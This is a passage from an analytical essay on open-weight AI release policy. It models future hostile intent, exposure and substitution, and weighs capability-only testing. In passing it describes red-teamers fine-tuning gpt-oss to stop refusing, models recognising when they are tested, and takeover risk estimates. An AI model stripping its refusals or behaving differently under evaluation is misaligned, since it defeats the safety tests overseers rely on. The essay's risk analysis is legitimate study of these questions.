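A developer that compares only the first two plans will publish, because 0.5 is more than 0. The third plan is much better, even though it gives up all of the first period's benefit. Its advantage comes entirely from what the developer learns while waiting. If the developer had to choose in advance what to do in the second period, waiting would be worth nothing, because publishing in that period without new information has an expected value of −5.5. The option value is therefore 4.5. Offering closed access during the first period would make waiting more valuable, since users would get some of the benefit in the meantime.

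The example makes waiting look more useful than it is, because it ends after two periods and an actor that is friendly in the second can never turn hostile. A real developer that waits a year and finds every capable government still friendly has learned only that none of them turned that year, and more waiting will never prove that they will stay friendly. Within a year or two, however, people may learn how much the model helps attackers, whether defenders have fixed the weaknesses it can exploit, and whether other models can do the same things. Option value is therefore a better argument for delaying a release, or for offering closed access first, than for refusing to release at all.

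The option can also lose its value if another developer publishes an equally capable model, because the developer that waited has then given up some benefit and kept little control in return. Waiting also causes irreversible losses, such as research that nobody did in the meantime, and some facts about how people use open weights can be learned only after a release.

### An illustration of exposure over time

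A simple model shows how a release's useful life interacts with changes in intent. Suppose an actor is benign on the day of release, turns hostile at a constant shift rate s, and then stays hostile. The harm the release adds falls at a constant decay rate d as substitutes, better defences and newer models arrive, so a fraction e^(−dt) of the original added harm remains after t years. Exposure is measured in actor-years, where one actor-year is one hostile actor holding the model for a year at its original level of added harm.

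The probability density for the actor turning hostile at time t is s·e^(−st). From then on, the remaining exposure is the area under the decay curve after t, which is e^(−dt)/d. Multiplying the two and integrating over all values of t gives:

Expected hostile exposure per actor = s / (d(s + d))

The result is the product of s/(s + d) and 1/d. If the release became obsolete at a random moment, at rate d, then s/(s + d) would be the chance that the actor turned hostile first, and 1/d would be the average useful life left at that point. An actor already hostile on release day would contribute the full 1/d.

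If a closed-access provider cuts the actor off L years after the shift, the exposure ends then, and the formula gains a factor of (1 − e^(−dL)).

Suppose there are 20 capable actors, all benign at release. With s = 0.02, each has about a 2% chance of turning hostile in any year, and with L = 0.25, a provider takes three months to end a hostile actor's access. If d = 0.1, the added harm halves about every seven years, and expected exposure is about 33 actor-years for open weights and 0.8 for revocable access. If d = 0.7, the added harm halves about every year, and expected exposure falls to about 0.8 actor-years for open weights and 0.13 for revocable access.

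Open weights that become obsolete quickly therefore produce about as much exposure as revocable access to a model that stays dangerous for a long time. In this mathematical model, revocable access always produces less exposure than open weights, by more than 32 actor-years when decay is slow and by less than one when it is fast. The decay rate also matters more than the shift rate. When the shift rate s is much smaller than the decay rate d, exposure is roughly s/d², so halving s halves the exposure, while halving d multiplies it by about four.

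The chance that at least one of the 20 actors turns hostile within five years is 1 − e^(−20 × 0.02 × 5), or about 86%, even though each actor has about a 90% chance of staying benign for that long. A developer could correctly judge that each capable actor will probably stay benign for the next five years and still be wrong to conclude that all of them probably will.

The 86% figure assumes that actors turn hostile independently, but allies tend to enter wars together. Several of the causes of change on Rosato's list, such as diplomatic realignments and shifts in power, can also affect many governments at once. Suppose the 20 actors form four blocs of five, and the members of a bloc always turn together. The chance that anyone turns hostile within five years then falls to about 33%, but at least five actors turn when it happens. Expected exposure stays at 33 actor-years, because each actor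 is still as likely to turn as before. The same exposure could do more damage if it came all at once, though, because defenders who could cope with one hostile government might not cope with five.

Hostile actors can also become benign again, although this does not reverse harm they have already done. If they do so at a yearly rate r, the formula becomes s/(d(s + r + d)). With r = 0.1, so that hostility lasts ten years on average, exposure from the 20 actors falls from 33 to about 18 actor-years when d = 0.1. When d = 0.7, it falls only from 0.79 to 0.70, because the model is obsolete before most hostile actors have had time to change. The same correction applies to actors that are hostile on release day, each of which contributes about 5.5 actor-years instead of 10 when d = 0.1. Judging a release only by today's enemies therefore overstates the danger from them and also overlooks the danger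 from today's friends.

The figures for revocable access depend on the provider noticing a hostile shift and acting within three months, which may be optimistic. In the 2013 article *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Yarhi-Milo studied how British and American officials judged the intentions of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, using interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. Political leaders relied heavily on their own theories and on vivid impressions, such as those from personal meetings, while intelligence agencies prioritized military inventories. Observers with different starting beliefs could interpret the same reassuring act as sincere or as a trick. An AI company is unlikely to judge a government's intentions better than these officials did, although, unlike a foreign ministry, it can see what its customers ask for.

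If the provider took two years to cut off access, exposure at d = 0.1 would be about 6 actor-years instead of 0.8. At d = 0.7 it would be about 0.6, not far below the 0.8 for open weights. Hostile customers can also open accounts under false names. So if the sceptics are right that changes of intent are hard to detect, the case for relying on present intent is weaker, but a provider also gains less from being able to revoke access.

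### Whether the argument forbids every release

The expected harm from a release is the 33 actor-years of exposure multiplied by the harm that one hostile actor would add in a year by using this model instead of the best substitute. If that added harm is 0.01 deaths, the release would be expected to cause about a third of a death over its whole life, compared with about 33,000 deaths if it is 1,000. The complaint that worries about distant intent could justify banning almost anything has force because almost anyone might turn hostile eventually, but how much those worries matter depends on the model. The same fears about future coups would be irrelevant to the release of a small translation model but decisive for a model that could guide a weapons programme.

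This reply does not fully answer the objection. For a very capable model, the argument can count heavily against a release even when every capable actor is friendly and nobody has done anything wrong. Harmless users then lose something because of what other people might later become. Societies accept this for explosives and some pathogens, but the loss is real, and people who value openness for its own sake will give it more weight. An analyst can also make the exposure as large as they like by adding imaginary future regimes, so an honest analyst has to state which actors they include and why.

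### Whether guessed probabilities are worth using

No one can measure how often a government's intent shifts the way an engineer measures how often a pump fails. Friedman (2014) notes in *War and Chance* that the most important judgements in international politics tend to be the most subjective, and that no known method reliably predicts wars or terrorist attacks. Friedman questions the conclusion many scholars and officials draw from this, that foreign policy debates should stay focused on the facts. Applied to open weights, that conclusion would mean judging a release by what people know about present actors and refusing to speculate about later ones.

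But a developer that ignores future intent is also guessing. It assumes s is zero for every capable actor for as long as the model remains useful, which is a more extreme guess than 1% or 5%. It is better to state a range for s and check whether the decision changes within it. The table gives expected exposure, in actor-years, for the same 20 actors and the same three-month cut-off.

| Shift rate (s) | Open weights, d = 0.1 | Revocable access, d = 0.1 | Open weights, d = 0.7 | Revocable access, d = 0.7 |
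|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 9.5 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.02 | 33 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 67 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.31 |

A tenfold difference in the assumed rate at which actors turn hostile changes the estimated exposure from open weights by a factor of seven to nine, while a sevenfold difference in the assumed decay rate changes it by a factor of 35 to 47. Two people who argue about a release in terms of coups and wars may therefore disagree mainly about how soon the model will be obsolete.

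Uncertainty about the decay rate also raises expected exposure. Suppose a developer thinks d is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7, and that s is 0.02. Its expected exposure is the average of 33 and 0.8, or about 17 actor-years. Using the average decay rate of 0.4 would instead give only 2.4. Henry warned about this mistake, because replacing an uncertain future with an average makes the irreversible choice look safer than it is. Not knowing how long the model will matter is therefore a reason for more caution about publishing, at least until people know more.

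If a release looks acceptable at s = 0.005 and unacceptable at s = 0.05, the model shows that the decision depends on s, but rough numbers can't establish which value is right.

### Greenblatt's costs and benefits

The decision to release a model depends on its expected benefits as well as its expected harms, since a model that would cause some deaths might prevent more. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers what would happen if developers published the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that the harm would be very large but does not treat it as decisive. He wrote the essay soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when the company said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to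 make weapons of mass destruction.

Greenblatt estimates that publishing such models would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world where developers publish none and closed models have good safeguards. Most of these expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He thinks open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%." An increase of exactly 0.1% would account for 30,000 deaths a year, so the total also depends on how far the increase exceeds 0.1% and on the possibility of worse pandemics. He calls the estimate quite uncertain but believes it is close to those of relevant experts. One reader of *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* calculated that 100,000 deaths a year would add about 4% to the average yearly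 death toll from epidemics since 1900, which is roughly 2.4 million when scaled to today's population.

Greenblatt's estimate depends heavily on how many at least slightly competent people want to commit bioterrorism, and he thinks that number could rise sharply. A few heavily publicized early attacks might inspire imitators, as mass shootings have in the United States. The shift rate could then jump for many people at once, after the weights were already public.

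His figure is also yearly, and a developer considering a permanent release would need the total. If the added harm began at 100,000 deaths a year, the total would be about a million with a decay of d = 0.1, or about 143,000 with d = 0.7. Greenblatt expects the risk to grow for a time rather than decline steadily, as people design more dangerous viruses and knowledge of them spreads, until much better defences eventually remove it. But his estimate covers all open models at this level together, so one more release would add much less if similar models were already available.

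Greenblatt values the yearly harm at $100 billion to $1 trillion, valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million. Ordinary economic benefits would match that harm only if open weights raised GDP by around 0.1% to 1% compared with releasing the same models in closed form. He doubts they would, so he thinks such releases would do net harm if judged on ordinary benefits alone.

He still thinks they would probably do more good than harm, because they could reduce a larger danger. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights let researchers outside AI companies study a model's internal workings and retrain it freely, which could help them learn to make AI safe. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do. 100,000 deaths are about 0.0012% of a world population of about 8.2 billion, so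 open release would offset a year of the harm he expects if it lowered that 20% by about 0.0012 percentage points.

This arithmetic makes the conclusion look stronger than it is. The larger risk is so big that a tiny assumed effect on it can outweigh almost any nearer harm, and nobody has measured that effect. Greenblatt does not try to justify the assumed effect fully, and he acknowledges that open weights could also increase the larger risks by helping more people advance AI. One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could provide most of the research benefit by publishing models too weak to help a terrorist much.

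Greenblatt's advice reflects these doubts. He would not campaign for releases that impose "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and he says that a company making such a release on its own authority would be acting aggressively. But he also thinks people mainly worried about AI takeover should not campaign against releases at this level of ability, partly because open weights are popular and the fight would take a lot of effort. He would change his mind about models that could greatly speed up AI research, copy themselves and survive without human help, or accelerate the development of new biological weapons. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, so his judgement may not apply to models that developers might release now.

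He does favour measures that reduce the harm of a release without preventing it. Removing dangerous virology from the training data might cut the risk to a half or a third, although a determined user could train the model on that material again. He thinks stricter screening by companies that make DNA to order could remove most of the risk at this level. It would work whether a customer had always been hostile or had only recently become so.

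Greenblatt also says that the benefits of open weights would be substantially lower if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to their closed models. A company could withdraw that access from anyone who turned hostile, so the research would not require a permanent release. But the researchers would then depend on the company's goodwill, which can also change.

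## The case for leaving intent out and judging capability alone

Nobody can directly observe what capable actors want now or will want later, so any estimate of their intent is partly a guess. A developer can avoid the guess by assuming that some capable actor will be hostile while the model is still useful, and asking only what that actor could do with it. In Singer's terms, the developer stops estimating intent and judges capability, for which there is better evidence. A developer can test a model's skill at biology or hacking before release, and other people can repeat the tests on the same weights, but no comparable test exists for what the next government of a friendly country will want.

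RAND's *Terrorism Net Assessment* rates threats by their intent, capabilities and access to targets. But a counterterrorism agency that misjudges a group can revise its assessment the next year and reassign its officers. A developer can't recall released weights, so it has more reason to base the release decision on what the model can do, which would stay the same even if a coup changed an adversary's intent.

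### How safety policies describe attackers

AI companies already largely leave intent out. In his master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), James Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve AI developers as they stood on 21 April 2026. He extracted every phrase describing the people who might misuse a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

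Most of the phrases describe skill or resources. Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert", Google DeepMind's to "low to medium resourced actors", and Microsoft's to people with PhD-level education. The startup Magic gives one of the most detailed descriptions, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million worth of computing. The policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker in either area. A few phrases mention aims, such as "terrorists" in OpenAI's policy and "malicious" in Magic's, but none of them indicates how likely a capable person is to have such aims.

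Zhang argues that vague labels make test results hard to compare, because two companies that seem to measure the same risk may have different attackers in mind. He proposes describing every attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure such as laboratories, financial capacity, and time horizon. Each has four or five levels. Financial capacity, for example, runs from under $1,000 to more than $10 million.

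None of the six attributes is intent, because Zhang derived them from "the capacities that would be helpful to adversaries". This makes sense for his purpose, since someone designing an experiment needs to know how skilled the participants should be and can assign them a goal. But the omission shows in one of his own examples, a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone, has little money and uses a shared university laboratory. A colleague there with equal training and savings, but no wish to hurt anyone, would get the same rating on every attribute except time horizon.

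Zhang defines time horizon as how long an actor pursues a harmful objective, including preparation, with levels from under a day to more than six months. He based the levels partly on American terrorism cases, 98% of which lasted no more than three years, and partly on how long hackers stay inside a network before being detected (a median of 14 days in 2025). Both datasets cover only people who were already pursuing an attack. Someone who worked harmlessly in a laboratory for nine years and then planned an attack for four months would have a time horizon of four months. Time horizon therefore measures how long an actor can keep up an effort, not whether a harmless actor will become hostile or a hostile one will give up.

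Zhang also found that the most detailed descriptions came from developers of closed models, while major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had published little of the kind. Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, helped to fill this gap in November 2026 by publishing a framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides the users of a released model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. A release reaches all of them at once, and a professional team can remove the safeguards and repost the model for ordinary users. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers may need lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones, and should assess the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of the weights.

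They ask developers to consider "a distribution of possible downstream model variants", because users will modify what they download. Their chapter on risk analysis includes no similar distribution of what those users may want. In that chapter, they recommend new tests after changes to a model's training data, architecture, tools or mode of release, but do not mention a change in who might misuse the model.

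One passage in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer to considering intent. It says that actors bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights. This is a kind of trust, but it depends on enforcement rather than friendliness and would have to end if enforcement ended.

### A worst-case test that allowed a release

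OpenAI assessed the risks of its open model gpt-oss almost entirely by capability before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They then acted as this adversary would, training the model to stop refusing requests and training it further on biology, with a web browser, and on hacking challenges. They did not estimate how likely such an adversary was to exist.

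The modified gpt-oss model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in biology, chemistry or hacking, and OpenAI published the weights.

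Assuming a hostile user therefore does not rule out every release. OpenAI could accept this one because the model was not very dangerous in anyone's hands and substitutes existed, but those conditions may not last. OpenAI was already treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as High in biology at the time, and open models have since stayed only months behind closed ones. The same threshold would probably block many of the open models that developers could release today, and a fixed capability threshold will eventually block every strong model. A rule based only on marginal risk may block none, because a long series of small increases may never trigger it. Developers can't use test results alone to decide where to stop between these two rules.

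As a compromise, Tse and colleagues sort models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone for no release. In the yellow zone, a developer might let only approved users download the weights. But approving users brings intent back into the decision, and an approved user who later turns hostile will still have the weights.

Capability is also harder to establish than the argument implies. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that current tests can show a system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." That month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Tse and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing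 them. Capability is still much easier to measure than a future government's intent, but a developer who judges capability alone also has to rely on an estimate.

### Anthropic's call for mandatory testing

In July 2026, Anthropic proposed using capability to determine which models must be tested. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, had just come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed a letter against restricting open weights, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Anthropic did not sign it. On 27 July, Amodei wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good."

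Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Developers would test for cyber and biological risks and check whether the model behaves as intended. He thought open models might be riskier than closed ones, but wrote that the answer "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance." Testing can show what a hostile person could do with a model and how easily they could remove its safeguards. A regulator who relies only on test results still has to assume how many hostile people there will be.

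Amodei does consider intent elsewhere in the post. His main worry is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States has, so he wants to keep advanced chips out of China. In his view, this danger doesn't depend on whether the models have open weights. Treating chips and weights differently is defensible, because a government can tighten or lift an export control as its relations with another state change, but it can't restrict access to weights once they are published.

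Critics accuse Anthropic of talking down open models to protect its business, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Amodei denies this, and the rule would cover Anthropic's own models too, but it could still be harder on open developers. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) proposes holding equally capable models to the same standards, but judging the risk of each model as deployed, with its active safeguards. A closed model could therefore pass because of a filter that users could remove from an open model. This reflects a real difference in risk, but it means that a rule triggered by capability could treat equally capable models differently.

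The framework uses a cruder test than capability. It covers developers that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. Until then, a small company could publish a dangerous model without being covered. The framework also suggests that, in extreme cases, an agency could require restrictions on access to models already in use, but no agency could enforce that against every copy of an open model.

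A later proposal would block models based on the harm they threaten. Politico obtained a confidential draft in October, and TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) gives its limits as more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These limits would allow many capable models. But to decide whether a model threatens that many deaths, a regulator has to either judge how likely anyone is to attempt an attack on that scale or assume that someone will.

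### What it costs to assume hostility

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, quote a formula that makes this assumption explicit:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Judging capability alone means setting the formula's middle term, the probability of hostile intent, to one, which treats hostility as certain. The argument from future intent uses the same formula but estimates that probability from a distribution of possible intents, so the capability-only rule is a special case of it.

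Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, object that capability is only the source of a risk and that capability thresholds don't account for how attackers behave. They instead estimated the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage for nine kinds of cyberattack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that all four factors contributed to the added risk from AI, with none playing the key role. The estimates are tentative, but they suggest that AI can increase the number of attacks as well as their quality, which a test of capability alone would not measure.

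American military planners have had a similar dispute. In the early 2000s, the Pentagon under Donald Rumsfeld moved towards planning for what an enemy might be able to do, rather than for particular enemies. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* quotes the retired officer Ralph Peters, who compared this approach to buying flood insurance while your house is on fire. CSIS's *Bad Idea* calls the dispute over whether threat assessments matter to such planning largely false. The dispute is partly false for AI too, because even a capability test requires some assumption about the attacker.

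The error from treating hostility as certain depends mainly on how many actors could misuse the model. The exposure formula from the argument about future intent contains s/(s + d), the chance that a single actor turns hostile before the model is obsolete. If N such actors turn hostile independently, the chance that at least one does so before then is Ns/(Ns + d). The table uses invented shift rates, and its last column applies the full exposure formula.

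| Actors able to misuse the model | Shift rate (s) | Chance that at least one turns hostile in time, d = 0.1 | Same chance, d = 0.7 | Expected exposure in actor-years, d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stable states | 0.005 | 13% | 2% | 1.4 |
| 20 governments | 0.02 | 80% | 36% | 33 |
| 10 million people | 0.00001 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 10,000 |

Among ten million strangers, the assumption that someone will turn hostile is almost exactly right. Among three stable states, the same assumption overstates the chance about eightfold if the model becomes obsolete slowly and nearly fiftyfold if it becomes obsolete quickly. A capability test that gives the same result for both groups therefore does not show a large difference in risk between them.

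Even a developer who correctly assumes that someone will turn hostile can underestimate the harm, because it depends on how many actors do. When d is 0.1, a single actor who is hostile from the day of release accounts for 10 actor-years. A developer who plans for one such adversary would overestimate the exposure from the three states and underestimate the exposure from the ten million people by a factor of a thousand. The rows do not rank the total harm, because a hostile state could do far more damage in a year than a hostile individual.

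Let B be the benefit of publishing a model instead of offering closed access, H the expected harm if at least one capable actor turns hostile in time, and p the chance that this happens. The capability-only rule allows a release when B is greater than H, and the future-intent rule allows it when B is greater than pH. The assumption therefore matters in practice only when B is between pH and H. If B is 10, H is 40, d is 0.1 and only the three stable states could misuse the model, the expected harm is about 5. The capability-only rule would then block the release and forgo a net benefit of about 5. If ten million people could misuse the model and H were still 40, both rules would block the release. If H were only 4, both would allow it, whoever the users were.

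A developer loses little by leaving intent out when a great many people could misuse the model, or when the model is too weak to do much harm in anyone's hands. The same is true when the possible harm is so great that even a small chance of hostility would rule out a release, or when closed access would provide nearly all the benefits. In these cases, intent would be difficult to estimate, and the estimate would not change the decision.

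Leaving intent out has the greatest drawback for a valuable model that only a few stable actors could misuse. Such models may exist, since Tse and colleagues think the risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, who can afford to run and modify them. But computing gets cheaper, and a professional team can publish a version that is easier to misuse. Even a developer who can name only three states capable of misusing the model at release would need to estimate how many other actors will be able to misuse it before it becomes obsolete.

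## The case that permanence matters little because substitutes arrive

A copy of a model's weights lasts as long as someone keeps the file, but the danger it adds may fade much sooner. Rival developers publish models that are just as good, and running a model of a given ability gets cheaper. Software companies fix the flaws the older model could have found, and rich governments build or steal models of their own. An actor that turns hostile five years after a release may gain nothing from the old weights that it couldn't get elsewhere.

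On this view, intent does change, but a change matters only if it happens before the release's marginal risk has faded. The view therefore depends on that risk having a high decay rate, d. In the earlier example of 20 friendly actors, raising d from 0.1 to 0.7 cut the expected exposure from about 33 actor-years to 0.8. If the true rate is well above 0.7, the danger from future changes of intent is very small.

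### Commey's model of delay

Developers usually withhold weights to slow down harmful users and give defenders time to prepare. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models which of three groups this delays. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can look for a substitute if a developer withholds its model. Opportunistic adversaries misuse whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations and software maintainers who could use the model for protection.

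Commey assumes that defenders and sophisticated adversaries each wait an exponentially distributed time for a substitute, so an actor's chance of finding one in the next month stays the same however long it has already waited. The rate λ combines every route to a substitute, including independent development, theft, access through intermediaries and another developer's release. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits (1/λ) are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. These rates are illustrative assumptions, and Commey lists both waiting times among six quantities that nobody has measured.

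If an actor finds substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt). Publishing the weights gives the actor something new only if it still lacks a substitute. At the baseline rates, the chance of this is 39% for sophisticated adversaries and 50% for defenders after one year, and 6% and 12% after three years. Withholding the weights therefore delays only actors without a substitute, and at these rates it delays defenders more than the adversaries it is aimed at. The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, after one year a release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders.

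Commey's e^(−λt) has the same form as the e^(−dt) used earlier for the harm a release still adds. In effect, λ is the part of d that comes from substitutes, and it varies between actors. It might be near 1 for a state agency. Commey suggests it may be near zero for opportunistic attackers, in which case a release gives them almost its full capability at any later date. That seems right only until another developer publishes an equal model, which opportunists can also download.

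Commey compares four policies by their total welfare, which is benefits minus harms, with later years counting for less. The model's units have no everyday meaning, so only the policies' ranking and the gaps between their scores matter. He also tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs and recorded which policy did best in each, then repeated this with narrower and wider input ranges.

| Policy | Welfare at baseline | Share of 2,048 points where it is best | Same share with wider ranges |
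|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with default safeguards | −1.11 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Early access for selected defenders, then public release | −1.07 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The shares are not probabilities that a policy is right, and Commey warns that they depend strongly on the ranges an analyst chooses. Controlled access is best at 7.7% of the points with the narrow ranges and 32.3% with the wide ones. Its share also depends more on the level of opportunistic misuse than on how fast adversaries find substitutes. It rises from 2.5% to 38% between the lowest and highest quarters of the range for opportunistic misuse, but falls from 25% to 13% between the slowest and fastest quarters for substitution speed.

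### Permanence and intent in the model

Commey's model does account for permanence, through a one-time irreversibility term for each policy. The term covers losses that arise because nobody can recall the copies and that the model does not count elsewhere. At baseline it is 0.38 for safeguarded open weights, 0.52 for minimally restricted weights and zero for controlled access. The analyst has to supply these numbers. If the term for safeguarded weights were above about 0.73 and everything else were unchanged, controlled access would beat immediate safeguarded release.

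In Commey's model, adversaries are hostile from the first day and defenders never become hostile. This assumption exaggerates the danger from actors who can find substitutes quickly, since the release adds little for someone who turns hostile in the fourth year. It also understates the danger from defenders. If a release is equally useful to both groups, it adds more capability to the group that finds substitutes more slowly, and Commey counts this as a benefit when that group is the defenders. If some of those defenders later become hostile, the release will have helped the people who had the fewest other ways to become capable.

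An analyst could put that risk into the irreversibility term, which seems the natural place for it, but the model offers no way to calculate it. The discount rate would then make the risk look small. Commey discounts the future at 35% a year in every test, so harm five years after release counts for about 17% of its full value and harm after ten years for 3%. A reader who cares about deaths in 2036 as much as deaths in 2026 can't conclude from the model that permanence matters little, because much of that conclusion comes from the discount rate.

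### The lag between open and closed models

The best public evidence on how quickly substitutes arrive comes from comparing open models with closed ones. The research group Epoch AI tracks how far open models lag behind and collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*. In October 2025, it estimated the average lag at around three months. It later found an average of four months for the period since January 2026, using an index that combines many tests. For cyber abilities alone, it estimated a lag of six to seven months in October 2026, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

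The four-to-seven-month cyber estimate mentioned earlier comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer tests.

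Other estimates of the lag are longer. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an overall lag of eight months, as measured by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably a better guide to the capability an attacker would get from an open model, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

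The lag has not shrunk steadily either. In the same comparison, it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Stanford HAI (2026) also found that the gap reopened in 2025 after briefly closing in 2024.

Suppose the developer of the best closed model published its weights today. If other developers kept publishing at their recent pace, an equally good open model from another developer would arrive anyway within roughly four to ten months. The table applies the earlier exposure formula to 20 friendly actors with a shift rate of 0.02. It uses each lag as an average waiting time and leaves out every other cause of decay.

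| Basis for the estimate | Average wait | Implied d | Expected exposure, in actor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all abilities | 4 months | 3.0 | 0.04 |
| Epoch AI, cyber | 6.5 months | 1.8 | 0.12 |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 9 months | 1.3 | 0.22 |
| Commey's baseline for sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 0.95 | 0.43 |

All four figures are far below 33. In these examples, a single actor that is already hostile on release day contributes between a third of an actor-year and a little over one. That actor would matter more than 20 friendly actors who might later turn hostile. If substitutes arrive this fast, a developer deciding on one release can concentrate on actors who already intend harm.

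The figures change if the decision covers more than one release. Most of the substitutes behind these estimates are open models, which nobody can withdraw. When a second developer publishes an equally capable model, the first release stops adding harm, but a newly hostile government still has a dangerous model to use. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release hardly matters because another will follow, even though the releases together matter a great deal.

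A government deciding whether to allow any open models above a certain level has to compare allowing them with a world where none exist. In that world, the only substitutes would be domestic development, stolen weights and foreign releases that the government can't prevent. If these took ten years on average to reach the same 20 actors, d would be 0.1 and the exposure would return to 33 actor-years. A fast substitution rate therefore justifies a single developer's release much better than it justifies a policy that lets every developer publish.

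That defence also weakens the case for the single release. If an equal open model is four months away, most users will soon get the benefits anyway, so the release makes both good and bad uses possible a few months earlier. Commey's model largely leaves this out because it holds opportunistic misuse and broad benefits, such as privacy and local control, constant after an immediate release.

### Falling prices and better defences

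The price of a given ability is falling quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example of a much faster fall than this average. The cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 750-fold within 18 months, from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

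*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the fall at five- to tenfold a year. It uses benchmark data that Epoch AI also collected, so the two results are not fully independent. It also cites earlier work in which the yearly fall ranged from about threefold on one mathematics test to as much as 1,000-fold at some levels of performance.

A 13-fold yearly fall in price is equivalent to a continuous rate of about 2.6, but that rate is not an estimate of d, which measures how quickly the added harm falls. Lower prices make little difference to an intelligence agency that can already afford a model, but they can give a poorer actor its first usable substitute, which makes an old release matter less. In AISI's simulated attack, a full run cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

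Falling prices also increase the number of capable actors. Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. A model that only a few companies and governments can run this year may have an equal on home computers next year. This year's release would then become obsolete sooner, but far more people would have the capability, and some of them may later turn hostile. The release adds little to that danger if developers would have built the smaller models anyway, but more if they made them by shrinking or copying the released model.

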